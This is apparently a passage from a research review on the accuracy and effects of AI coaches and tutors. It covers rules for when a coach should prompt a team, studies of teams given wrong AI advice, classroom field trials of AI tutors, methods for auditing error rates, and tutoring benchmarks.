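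The rule comes from TIC, a method that Seo, Han and Unhelkar tested on simulated agents in four tasks (*Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, 2023). Agents that received instructions at every step earned the most points, but this required many interruptions. Teams coached by TIC did better than teams without a coach, with relatively few prompts. Unlike people, the simulated agents always followed the advice.

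### Where the decision can go wrong

The coach can misread a player's intent. Even with simulated agents, TIC inferred the right intent only a little over 80% of the time in Movers and Flood, and about 60% in the other two tasks. Real players carrying a box are almost certainly heading for the truck, but players with empty hands could be heading for any of the three boxes. Intent is therefore hardest to infer when the partners most need to agree. If Alice and Rob are both walking to box 2 but Socratic infers that Alice is going to box 1, it may interrupt a team that was already coordinated. If it wrongly infers that they are going to the same box, it stays silent when the team needs help.

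Under its published rule, Socratic also treats the most likely intent as certain. Suppose there is a 55% chance that the partners are heading for different boxes, which would lose them 10 points, and a 45% chance that they already agree. The expected gain from a perfect prompt is then 5.5 points, less than the 6 that the rule requires, but Socratic uses the full 10 in its calculation and issues the prompt. One version of TIC avoids this by staying silent when its confidence in the inferred intent is low.

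A poor model of behaviour can distort the estimated returns even if the coach reads every intent correctly. To test the model, Seo and colleagues gave it an intent, such as rescuing the people at the campsite, and simulated 1,000 attempts. It finished the job within 20 steps in 79% of attempts in Movers and 58% in Flood. These rates measure the model's performance rather than the accuracy of the prompts, but the model's failures do affect the advice. In Flood, it succeeded 88% of the time at the city hall, which has one person to rescue, and 38% at the campsite, which has two. That gives 0.88 expected rescues at the city hall and 0.76 at the campsite, so the estimated return could be higher for the city hall even though fewer people are there. This rough calculation ignores distances and the other vehicle, but the false gap of 0.12 would be enough to trigger a prompt, because the researchers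 set the cost of interrupting in Flood at zero and the threshold at 0.1.

The best plan can also be wrong because the coach has only the information its designers put into the task. A real fire crew might avoid a bridge because it looks unsafe, and a coach without that information would classify the crew's plan as a bad one.

Finally, correct advice can come too late. One participant complained of wasting a few moves because a suggestion arrived late, and in Flood, positive ratings of the coach's timing did not outnumber negative ones. Some delay is unavoidable with this method, because the coach can only detect a mistaken intent from moves that an earlier prompt would have prevented. Waiting until the coach is more certain would reduce false alarms but delay the remaining prompts further.

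### The trial

In the main trial, 60 people played both tasks online, each with a robot partner. Socratic coached a randomly chosen half of them during three test runs of each task.

| Task | Average score with Socratic | Average score without | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | 90.8 | 78.6 | 3.9 |
| Flood | 6.1 of 7 rescued | 5.3 of 7 rescued | 2.3 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and the Movers scores already include a deduction of one point per prompt. Scores in Movers also varied much less when teams had the coach (a standard deviation of 8.4, versus 21.7 without it), which suggests that it helped mainly by preventing very slow runs.

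These averages already include any harm from wrong prompts, so the prompts helped more than they hurt. But the trial cannot show how many prompts were wrong or how much harm each wrong one did. Players no longer clicked on their destinations, so there is no direct record of when Socratic misread them, and the researchers did not deliberately give any group wrong prompts. They also did not test players later without the coach, so the scores show how well players performed with its help, but not whether they became better at coordinating. Each team had only one human member, so the trial also cannot show how two people would react to the same prompt.

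### Allowing for wrong advice

Socratic's rule treats the predicted gain as if it were certain. To allow for mistakes, suppose that a prompt is right with probability *q*, gains the team *B* points when it is right, and loses *H* points when it is wrong. The coach should then speak only if

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*H* + *c*, which means *q* > (*H* + *c*) / (*B* + *H*).

If *B* is 7, *H* is 10 and *c* is 1, *q* must exceed 11/17, or about 65%. A coach that is right 60% of the time would lose the team an average of 0.8 points per prompt. Under its own rule, Socratic would send the prompt whatever the value of *q*, because 7 is more than 6.

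The same formula gives the smallest gain that justifies a prompt. The figures below are again based on an assumed loss of 10 points for a wrong prompt and 1 point for an interruption.

| Chance that the prompt is right | Smallest gain worth a prompt |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8.3 points |
| 70% | 5.7 points |
| 80% | 3.8 points |
| 90% | 2.2 points |

Under these assumptions, Socratic's fixed minimum of 6 points suits a coach that is right about 69% of the time. With the same minimum, a more reliable coach would speak too rarely and a less reliable one too often. Seo and colleagues chose the minimum by testing values on simulated people who behaved as the learned model predicts. Such tests can account for some misread intents, but they can't show whether the model itself is wrong about people.

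The chance that a prompt is right also depends on how often the team is misaligned. Suppose a coach checks a team 100 times, detects 80% of real misalignments and raises a false alarm at 10% of the other checks. A new team that is misaligned at 30 of the checks gets 24 right prompts and 7 false ones, so *q* is 77%. An experienced team that is misaligned at 5 checks gets 4 right prompts and 9 or 10 false ones, so *q* is about 30%. With the values of *B*, *H* and *c* above, the coach should speak to the new team but not to the experienced one, even though it detects misalignment equally well in both.

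A team could limit the damage by rejecting wrong prompts, but checking them takes time. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out when a rational person should accept an AI's advice instead of solving the problem alone. If a right decision is worth 1 point, the person should accept when the AI's chance of being right is at least

own accuracy − cost of solving the problem / (1 + penalty for a mistake).

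For someone who is right 90% of the time, with a penalty of 1 and a cost of 0.5, this is 65%. If time pressure doubles the cost to 1, the figure falls to 40%. A busy person may then reasonably accept advice that is wrong more often than right, so designers of a coach for urgent tasks cannot rely on users to catch its mistakes.

### Wrong advice to a whole team

A wrong comment to one student affects one piece of work, but a wrong prompt to a team can redirect everyone at once or split the team. If both partners in Movers follow a bad prompt to a distant box, they lose some steps. If only one follows it, they end up at different boxes and neither can lift anything. A wrong prompt can therefore do more harm when only one partner follows it than when both do, and even a right prompt can do harm if only one follows it. Socratic assumes that a person accepts its advice 90% of the time. If two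 people decided independently at that rate, both would follow a prompt 81% of the time and exactly one would 18% of the time.

Few experiments have measured what wrong AI advice does to teams. The ones described here tested the AI as a decision aid or a teammate, not as a coach, and none tested the teams later without the AI.

The largest of these studies, *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), asked 93 individuals and 92 groups of two or three to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a program that some US states have used for this purpose, and the groups discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. Groups followed wrong predictions 68% of the time, compared with 53% for individuals. They also followed right predictions more often (76% compared with 63%), so their overall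 accuracy was about the same. Some groups used the program as a tiebreaker when they could not agree, which lets the AI decide the cases that members find hardest.

A smaller experiment found the opposite. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and six teams of four. A simulated chatbot offered them answers with reasons. The researchers made six of these answers wrong, all after a run of nine correct ones meant to build trust. The wrong answers misled teams less often than individuals. Teams finished with 75 to 79% of the puzzles right, and individuals with 69%.

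Six teams are too few to be sure, but the type of task may explain the difference. A student who has solved a puzzle can show the others why the chatbot is wrong, but people in a chatroom can't prove that a defendant will not reoffend. On these cases, neither the people nor the program did much better than chance. The students also wrote down their own answers before they saw the chatbot's, so each team had four independent opinions to compare with the chatbot's answer. The groups judging defendants saw the program's prediction from the start. If these explanations are right, a team is more likely to catch a coach's mistake when its members can check the advice against something they all can see and have already formed their own views, but prompts during an urgent task often meet neither condition.

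Wrong advice can be more persuasive when several AI systems agree on it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams, each with two AI teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw the AIs' answers, and then gave a final one. When the players were right at first, wrong advice led them to abandon their answer only 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. An AI could also do harm by confirming a mistake. When one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one, the players failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. Two copies of one coach, or two coaches built on the same language model, would probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that their advice is right.

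### False alarms and ignored advice

If a coach is often wrong, people may stop listening to it, and then its right prompts are wasted too. Suppose the team follows a fraction *p* of the prompts, whether they are right or wrong, but loses time to every interruption. The coach should then speak only if

*p* × [*qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*] > *c*.

With the same values as before, a coach whose team follows every prompt needs to be right 65% of the time to justify interrupting. This rises to 71% if the team follows half of the prompts, and to 82% if it follows a quarter. A coach that has lost its team's trust therefore has to be more accurate. The requirement would be lower if people ignored mainly the wrong prompts.

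The quiz tournament offers some evidence that errors make teams use an AI less. On another type of question, the AI teammates could answer on their own, and a wrong answer barred the whole team from answering that question. Teams could mute an AI, which stopped it from answering on its own for the rest of the game. One AI answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question whose answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it.

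Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. But the teams were poor at judging when to mute. In 73% of cases they muted an AI too late, and in 18% they muted it too early, by an average of about ten questions in a 20-question game. A team that mutes an AI after a few early mistakes also loses the correct answers it would have given later.

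The tournament provides only indirect evidence about false alarms from a coach. Muting is a deliberate choice, but someone who receives many useless prompts may gradually stop reading them without deciding to. Muted AIs also kept making suggestions on the other type of question, so the players had not rejected them entirely.

### Too many prompts or too few

The best evidence on real-time advice to teams of several people comes from ASIST, a four-year programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to Arizona State University's *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), the programme's data from 1,160 games form the largest public dataset on teams of people and AI. In one ASIST study, teams of three searched a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft and carried victims to safety. One of six AI advisers watched each team and sent it text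 messages.

Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted AI advisers' messages to teams by type. About 30% were praise or encouragement. Teams tended to score lower when a larger share of their messages was of this type (a correlation of −0.24), and higher when a larger share was useful information, such as the location of a shortcut (0.32). In one 15-minute mission, an adviser told the team to keep going and do its best teamwork 38 times, and praised it for adapting another 11 times.

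These messages contained no wrong advice, so any harm would have come from distraction. But the correlations are weak and do not prove that praise lowered the scores, since struggling teams may have received more encouragement. The analysis also used each message type's share of the total, so teams with a larger share of praise had a smaller share of other messages, including the useful ones.

Teams can also do poorly with an adviser that says little. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) describes the adviser that intervened least. Its 13 teams had the lowest mission scores in the programme, although they had also started with weaker gaming skills. The adviser tracked aspects of teamwork such as coordination and motivation but had no model of the rescue task, and its designers set many of its assumptions by guesswork.

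One of the adviser's prompts asked the team to help a player who had at least five unanswered requests. Unanswered requests became less frequent afterwards in only 2 of the 20 games in which the adviser sent this prompt. The adviser may have counted the requests correctly, but their number had almost no relation to the final score, so the players may have had good reason to ignore the prompt. Another prompt, about a player who was not responding to a teammate, was followed by fewer missed responses in 12 of 18 games. This is weak evidence that the prompt helped, because a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 18 tosses about one time in eight, and play often improves after a bad moment even without a prompt.

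These advisers can fairly be compared with a human doing the same job. Across the programme's experiments, teams with a human adviser did not score significantly better than teams with no adviser.

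## Do AI coaches harm learning in real courses, and are errors the cause?

Researchers have tested AI coaches on thousands of students in ordinary courses, with results ranging from lower grades to large gains. Such field trials are still scarce. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) found 52 papers with causal evidence on AI in education. Of the 32 added since their previous review, only five studied students in US schools.

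If test scores fall after students use an AI coach, its mistakes may have misled them. The coach may instead have given correct answers so readily that students stopped thinking, or students may have put less effort into the rest of the course. If scores hardly change, students may not have used the coach. A trial measures the combined effect of these factors, and researchers can identify the cause only if they vary one factor at a time or record in detail what students did.

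### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a large high school in Turkey, where Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two versions of GPT-4 in mathematics lessons. The trial ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, pupils practised a topic and then took a test without help. Some practised with a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a guarded version that gave hints but not answers, and the rest with only their textbook and notes. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the textbook group:

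| Version of GPT-4 | Practice problems solved | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Guarded | 127% more | About the same |

The plain version solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of attempts and made arithmetic errors in 8%. These errors are therefore a plausible cause of the loss. They probably also explain why pupils solved fewer practice problems with the plain version than with the guarded one, even though only the plain version gave full answers.

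Bastani and colleagues favour a different explanation, that pupils relied too heavily on the plain chatbot. Many asked it for the answer and so skipped the work that would have taught them the method. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they also overestimated how much they had learned, so they had little reason to change how they used it.

The guarded version's results seem to support this explanation, because pupils who got only hints did no worse on the test. But the researchers had also given that version the correct solution to each problem and hints designed by teachers. Its users therefore saw fewer mistakes as well as fewer answers, and the comparison cannot show which of these protected them.

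### Why correct help can reduce learning

To solve a problem alone, a pupil has to choose a method, carry it out and notice when it fails. If the coach gives a full solution, the pupil does none of these. They can follow each line and feel they understand it without finding out whether they could have produced it. On a test, they have to choose the method themselves, perhaps for the first time.

Contractor and Reyes describe the incentives behind this in a mathematical model of a student who divides effort between researching and writing an essay. Both add to the student's knowledge, and the essay improves with that knowledge and with the writing. An AI that explains things makes research more productive, so the student learns more. An AI that can write the essay makes the student's own effort less necessary for a good result, so the student puts in less and learns less, even if the AI makes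 no mistakes.

Which effect is larger depends on how students use the AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gain faded for students who had the AI write for them. Only 9% of the AI users used it only for this, and the average gain was still 0.21 standard deviations after a week, down from 0.28. Because students chose how to use the AI, these 9% may also have differed from the others in ways that affect learning, such as motivation.

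Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, give more evidence that AI tutors don't always harm learning. They randomly gave 334 university students a textbook alone, an AI tutor available only after some independent reading, or an AI tutor without restrictions. Students with access to the tutor learned more and put no less effort into reading.

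Even when a coach is accurate, the kind of help it gives can matter. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults to write equations for the dimensions of fenced enclosures. After each attempt, one group saw the correct equation, a second also saw a general explanation, and a third saw both plus a comment on their own mistake. A fourth group instead talked with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had the correct equation but asked questions to guide them towards it.

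Neither kind of explanation reliably improved test scores compared with seeing the correct equation alone. The group that answered Gemini's questions scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the groups that read explanations, although the researchers had predicted no benefit. That group's sessions took nearly twice as long, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. Participants took the test straight after practice, so the experiment does not show how long the gain lasts.

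### Little use and a small gain

Students may choose not to use a coach that withholds answers. This seems to have happened in Tennessee, where Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy. In each of 18 middle schools, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use the website and its tutor in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. The trial covered two school years and 53 groups of pupils, each made up of one grade in one school.

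The programme raised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. That average includes pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. The estimated gain for a pupil who took part throughout the second year was 0.14. Asher and colleagues point out that earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor found gains of about 0.10 at the same level of use. The practice alone could therefore account for most or all of the improvement.

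Nearly every pupil (96%) tried Khanmigo, but few used it much. The typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but the number of messages did not detectably change. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students.

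Low use limits the harm a coach can do as well as the benefit. Khanmigo's mistakes could have affected only the pupils who talked to it. It was also set up not to give answers away, so over-helping is also an unlikely explanation for the small gain. But the trial cannot isolate the tutor's effect, because the pupils who had Khanmigo also got a new practice website, Khan Academy. Some of the comparison classes used other practice software and some used none. A third group with Khan Academy but not Khanmigo would have shown what the AI added.

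In a smaller experiment with one class in the same district, Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly varied whether pupils had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after making mistakes. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right. The estimated effect on a short test a week later was positive, but too small and imprecise to establish a benefit.

### A large loss with few users

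A university trial found a much larger effect in the opposite direction, although even fewer students used the tutor. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a study assistant based on GPT-4o at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They matched 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half to add the assistant to their course websites. The courses had 2,379 students in total.

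Where the matched instructors taught the same course, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, the loss was 0.29, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 lower in the same-course sections. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

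Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that these effects are implausible because so few students used the tutor. Only about 15% of those with access ever tried it, and about 40% of those had just one session. A simple calculation supports his objection. Suppose the tutor lowered the grades only of students who used it. To produce an average loss of 0.29 across everyone with access, the users would have to lose an average of

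0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations.

That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3%. The same calculation for participation gives a drop of six standard deviations per user, which is hardly possible.

Too few students used the tutor for its answers to explain most of a loss that large across whole courses, whether those answers were wrong or were correct but given too readily. Some of the usage data are still consistent with the tutor helping too much. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. The tutor gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards the answer at the end of the term.

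If the loss is real, access must have affected people who never opened the tutor. For example, adding an official AI tool might have encouraged students to use ChatGPT more, or instructors might have changed how they taught. Liu and colleagues caution that readers should consider the wider AI environment. The trial did not control students' use of other AI tools in either group, so it cannot test the ChatGPT explanation.

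Chance differences between instructors could also explain the result. The trial included 2,379 students, but the researchers assigned instructors to the groups rather than individual students, and each group had only 15 instructors. Instructors differ in how strictly they grade and how many online quizzes they set. If a few strict graders happened to receive the tutor, grades would be lower in their courses even if the tutor had no effect. A common exam, marked by people who did not know which students had access to the tutor, would remove the differences in grading but not those in teaching.

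The university has not yet made the tool available across campus. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, says the study produced no clear findings (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*).

### A gain in lessons led by teachers

In the trial with the largest gain, the coach was a planned part of the lesson. Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI (2026), in *Teaching with Gemini*, studied 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. They randomly assigned half the classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up the main points. Teachers in both groups received the same training.

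Pupils in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more on a test that an outside organisation developed, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Data collection finished five days after the last lessons, according to the AEA RCT Registry, so the result does not show whether the gain lasted.

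Stronger pupils benefited more. The estimated gain rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation of initial mathematical skill, which implies a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above average and only about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below. Wrong advice could cause this gap if weaker pupils were less able to recognize it, but so could difficulty with reading or computers, which the Google team considers likely barriers.

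Classrooms used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for, so low use was not a problem here. The Tennessee pupils also had scheduled sessions, but they could practise without talking to Khanmigo, whereas the conversation with Gemini was the classroom activity. Gemini also seems to have rarely given too much help, since 76% of its messages contained guiding questions and only 2% gave a direct solution.

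These figures describe how Gemini taught, but not how accurate it was. The 0.26 already includes any harm from its mistakes, so the benefits outweighed the errors on average. Teachers may have corrected some mistakes in the class discussion but, unlike the human tutors in the UK trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), they did not check each message in advance. The Gemini trial also cannot separate Gemini's contribution from that of the pair work and the specially planned lessons, because the comparison classes did not follow the same lesson structure with a textbook or worksheet in place of Gemini.

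Another trial, described in AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*, gives more direct evidence that engagement can matter. It tested a system that chose each student's next problem to suit what they knew. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam without AI. They did not complete more problems, but they spent more time and made more attempts. A coach can therefore affect learning by changing how hard people work, even if its explanations are no more accurate.

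### Coaching and AI help at work

Field experiments with sales agents also found that some trainees cannot absorb all the feedback they get. Xueming Luo, Marco Qin and colleagues compared an AI coach with human managers and found that agents in the middle of the performance ranking gained most from the AI. *The impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) coaches on sales agents* (Fox School of Business, 2020) calls this pattern an inverted U. The lowest-ranked agents suffered most from information overload, while the highest-ranked were the most averse to AI advice. When the researchers restricted the amount of feedback, the lowest-ranked agents improved.

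Errors alone cannot explain this result, because shortening the feedback helped. The result also differs from over-helping, because the agents still had to make the sales calls themselves. Averaging the effect across all agents would have hidden the differences between them.

Other workplace studies have looked at AI assistants rather than coaches. In one, described by Contractor and Reyes, an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another, software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test without AI. Senior lawyers may learn from a draft because they know enough to judge it, while a developer new to a library can get working code without learning how it works. But beginners are also less able to spot mistakes, so a difference between experts and beginners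 does not by itself show whether the harm came from errors or from too much help.

### How to separate errors from over-helping

A trial could separate the effect of errors from the effect of being given full answers. Four groups of students would use versions of the same coach, two that give full answers and two that give only hints. In each pair, one version would contain deliberate errors and the other would contain none. A fifth group would practise without a coach.

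The Turkish trial tested something close to two of these versions, one giving full answers with many errors and the other giving hints with few errors. Comparing only those two can't show whether errors or over-helping caused the harm, as the invented test scores below illustrate. Over-helping causes all the harm in the middle column, and errors cause all of it in the last column.

| What students practise with | Test score if over-helping does the harm | Test score if errors do the harm |
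|---|---|---|
| Full answers, with errors | 50 | 50 |
| Full answers, no errors | 50 | 60 |
| Hints, with errors | 60 | 50 |
| Hints, no errors | 60 | 60 |
| No coach | 60 | 60 |

The first and fourth rows are the same in both columns, and the drop from 60 to 50 is the 17% loss that Bastani and colleagues found. Only the second and third rows would show the cause. The cause matters because a more accurate model would solve the problem in the last column but not the one in the middle.

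The experiments described so far each cover part of this design. The experiment with seeded errors in a statistics chatbot varied whether the advice was right, and Asher and colleagues varied the kind of help. Varying both in one experiment would also show whether wrong advice does more harm with one kind of help than with another. A wrong full answer might do more harm than a wrong hint, because the student can copy it without thinking. But a student who works through a problem with a wrong hint might remember the false rule better.

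Researchers could better separate the effects of errors from those of over-helping by adding errors to the coach's advice on only some topics, chosen at random for each student. Over-helping should lower test scores on every topic that a student practised with full answers. Errors should lower scores mostly on the topics where the coach was wrong, and students' wrong answers there should resemble the coach's. The trial would need both a retention test and a transfer test.

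Such a trial would need about 800 students, divided equally among the four versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of errors of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold. It would need about 3,100 to detect, with the same probability, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the harm from errors in full answers and the harm from errors in hints. Neither number includes the group without a coach, and both would be higher if researchers assigned whole classes instead of individual students.

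Measuring whether a false lesson lasts also raises an ethical problem, because researchers have to leave the lesson uncorrected until the delayed test. They could limit the risk by using invented material, as in the tissue experiments, or by choosing minor errors that would not affect a student's grade and correcting them straight after the test.

A less intrusive option is to study the mistakes a coach already makes. Researchers would record which practice problems it got wrong, then compare how its users and students without a coach score on test questions about the same topics. If errors caused the harm, the gap should be widest where the coach was wrong. The weakness is that a coach tends to make mistakes on difficult problems, which may also be the ones where students ask for the full answer.

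## What can be tested before deployment?

A trial needs hundreds of students to separate the effects of a coach's errors from its other effects. Developers can find many faults more cheaply before any trainee relies on the coach, though each cheaper method misses some kinds of harm.

### Expert audits

The cheapest useful test is to have people who know the subject read a sample of the coach's answers. Auditors can also grade each error by its likely effect on a trainee, because an error count gives a mistranslated word the same weight as a convincing false explanation. The scale below is one way to grade errors, with examples from the audits described earlier.

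| Severity | Likely effect on the trainee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Notices the error, or loses nothing by it | A comment on dog and cat owners mentions birds and fish |
| Moderate | Wastes time, but can find the error by checking | The coach rejects 0.3021 euro and gives the answer as 30 cents |
| Serious | Probably learns something false | The coach confuses ordinal with nominal variables |
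| Dangerous | Could injure someone by acting on it | A CPR device signals that shallow compressions are deep enough |

Suppose the auditors read 300 answers and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in 300 answers is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

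(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If the auditors find no serious errors in 300 answers, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, or 1,000 serious errors in 100,000 answers. When they find none, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers they read. To lower it to one in 10,000, they would have to read about 30,000 answers without finding a serious error. If they find one in the first 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

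Even these limits are too low if the answers are not independent. Suppose the 300 answers come from 30 conversations, and the coach's errors affect whole conversations, for example because it loads the wrong worksheet. The auditors then have only 30 independent observations, and the limit is 9.5%. Auditors also overlook errors. If they catch 80% of the serious ones, the limit for 300 independent answers rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

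A random sample can also miss an entire topic. If a coach always gets one kind of question wrong, and such questions make up 0.5% of its work, a sample of 300 answers has a 22% chance of containing none of them. Auditors can reduce this risk by reading extra answers on difficult topics and to trainees who were wrong, since the coaches in earlier audits made more errors in both. They should report the error rate for each group separately, because the combined sample no longer represents ordinary use.

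### How tutoring benchmarks work

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a standard way of scoring the answers. Developers can run one on a new model in hours and compare its score with other models' scores. Tutoring benchmarks try to measure both whether a model can solve a problem and how well it teaches.

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim et al., 2025) divides the work of a mathematics tutor into seven tasks. Two test a model's mathematical expertise by having it solve problems and break them into guiding questions. Three test whether it understands the student by having it judge whether a solution is right, find the first wrong step, and reach the correct answer despite a student's wrong one. In the last two, the model writes the tutor's next reply in a conversation, once with a simple instruction and once with a detailed list of good teaching habits.

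Most of these tasks have a correct answer, but a tutor's reply can be good in many ways. To score replies, Macina and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs in which one reply was better teaching than the other. The model gives each reply a number, *r*, and training pushes the numbers apart by minimizing

−log σ(*r* of the better reply − *r* of the worse reply − *m*),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *m* is larger when the two replies differ more in quality. On 482 new pairs, the trained scorer preferred an expert teacher's reply to a novice's 84% of the time. A tutor's result is its win rate, the share of its replies that the scorer prefers to a human teacher's.

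| Model | Problems solved | Finding the first mistake (0 to 1) | Win rate against teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 0.37 | 50% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro, Google's tutoring model | 94% | 0.57 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, built for mathematics | 88% | 0.47 | 6% |

A model can thus be good at mathematics and still teach badly. The models tested date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The win rate is also limited as a safety test, because the scorer learned to prefer questions and hints to ready-made answers, and a well-phrased hint can still mislead a student. Macina and colleagues note that the benchmark has no test for harmful replies and no conversations longer than ten turns.

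MRBench instead uses human ratings of 1,596 replies, written by people and seven language models, to 192 conversations in which a pupil has made a mistake in mathematics. Annotators rated each reply on eight points, such as whether it identifies the mistake, says where it is, or gives away the answer. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, analysed 2,444 replies from a later, larger dataset of the same type. They scored each reply from 0 to 8 by adding up four of the ratings. The larger models, which are now old, scored close to expert tutors on average and higher than novices. But they pressed students less often to check or explain their answers, and replies that did this tended to get higher ratings. The drawback of human labels is that someone has to rate every new model's replies by hand.

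The third benchmark, by Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025), in *TutorBench*, has 1,490 conversations in six science and mathematics subjects, more than half of them with images such as photographs of handwritten work. The tutor has to answer a follow-up question, assess a solution or give a hint. For each conversation, experts wrote a list of between 3 and 39 things that a good reply should or should not do. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then decides whether each one applies. Important criteria carry a weight of 5 and others a weight of 1, while serious faults carry −5. The score is

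total weight of the criteria that apply / total of the positive weights.

A hint might be graded on two important criteria worth 5 points each and three lesser ones worth 1 point each, with a 5-point penalty for revealing the answer. A hint that meets one important criterion and all three lesser ones scores 8 out of 13, or 62%. If it also reveals the answer, it scores 3 out of 13, or 23%.

The best model in the original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.7%. On Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark has since reached 68.6%, with GPT-5.4 Pro second at 56.6%. Newer models don't always score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 53.0%, less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leaderboard does not yet cover the current generation of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

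A score of 56% does not mean that the model fails students 44% of the time. Srinivasa and colleagues kept only conversations on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%, so the test leaves out most of the easy work that makes up a real tutor's day. The score also combines factual errors with missing examples and poor tone. To find out how often a model misleads students, a developer would need the results for the truthfulness criteria alone and would also have to test the model on ordinary questions.

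TutorBench's scoring can also penalize good coaching. GPT-5's study mode, which OpenAI designed for learning, scored 46.9%, compared with 55.3% for ordinary GPT-5. One reason is that study mode often ends with a question and waits for the student to answer, whereas TutorBench scores a single reply. But some of study mode's complete replies were also worse. In one case, it made a false acceptance by calling a student's wrong solution solid.

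General benchmarks can also miss errors about a particular tool or course. *CSTutorBench* (2026) has 17 questions about a block-based language for programming robots in middle school. All 11 models tested used suitable vocabulary at least 94% of the time, but their accuracy about what the blocks do ranged from 41% to 94%. A teacher can write such a test in a few days and use it to rule out the weakest models, but 17 questions are too few to show that the best one is safe. If 94% means one wrong answer in 17, the true error rate could still be as high as 25%.

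### Separating the tutor from the rater

Scores from human raters depend partly on who does the rating. If a strict rater marks one tutor's replies and a lenient rater marks another's, the second tutor will look better even if the two are equally good.

Shin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, used a version of the Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing, to separate these influences. Two experts each rated 249 exchanges between university students and CodeHelp, an AI tutor for programming, from spring 2024. They answered five questions about each reply, which gave 2,490 ratings. Four of the questions allowed "partial" as well as "yes" and "no", and the researchers counted "partial" as "no". The model assumes that

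log-odds of "yes" = quality of the reply − difficulty of the criterion − strictness of the rater + effect of the context.

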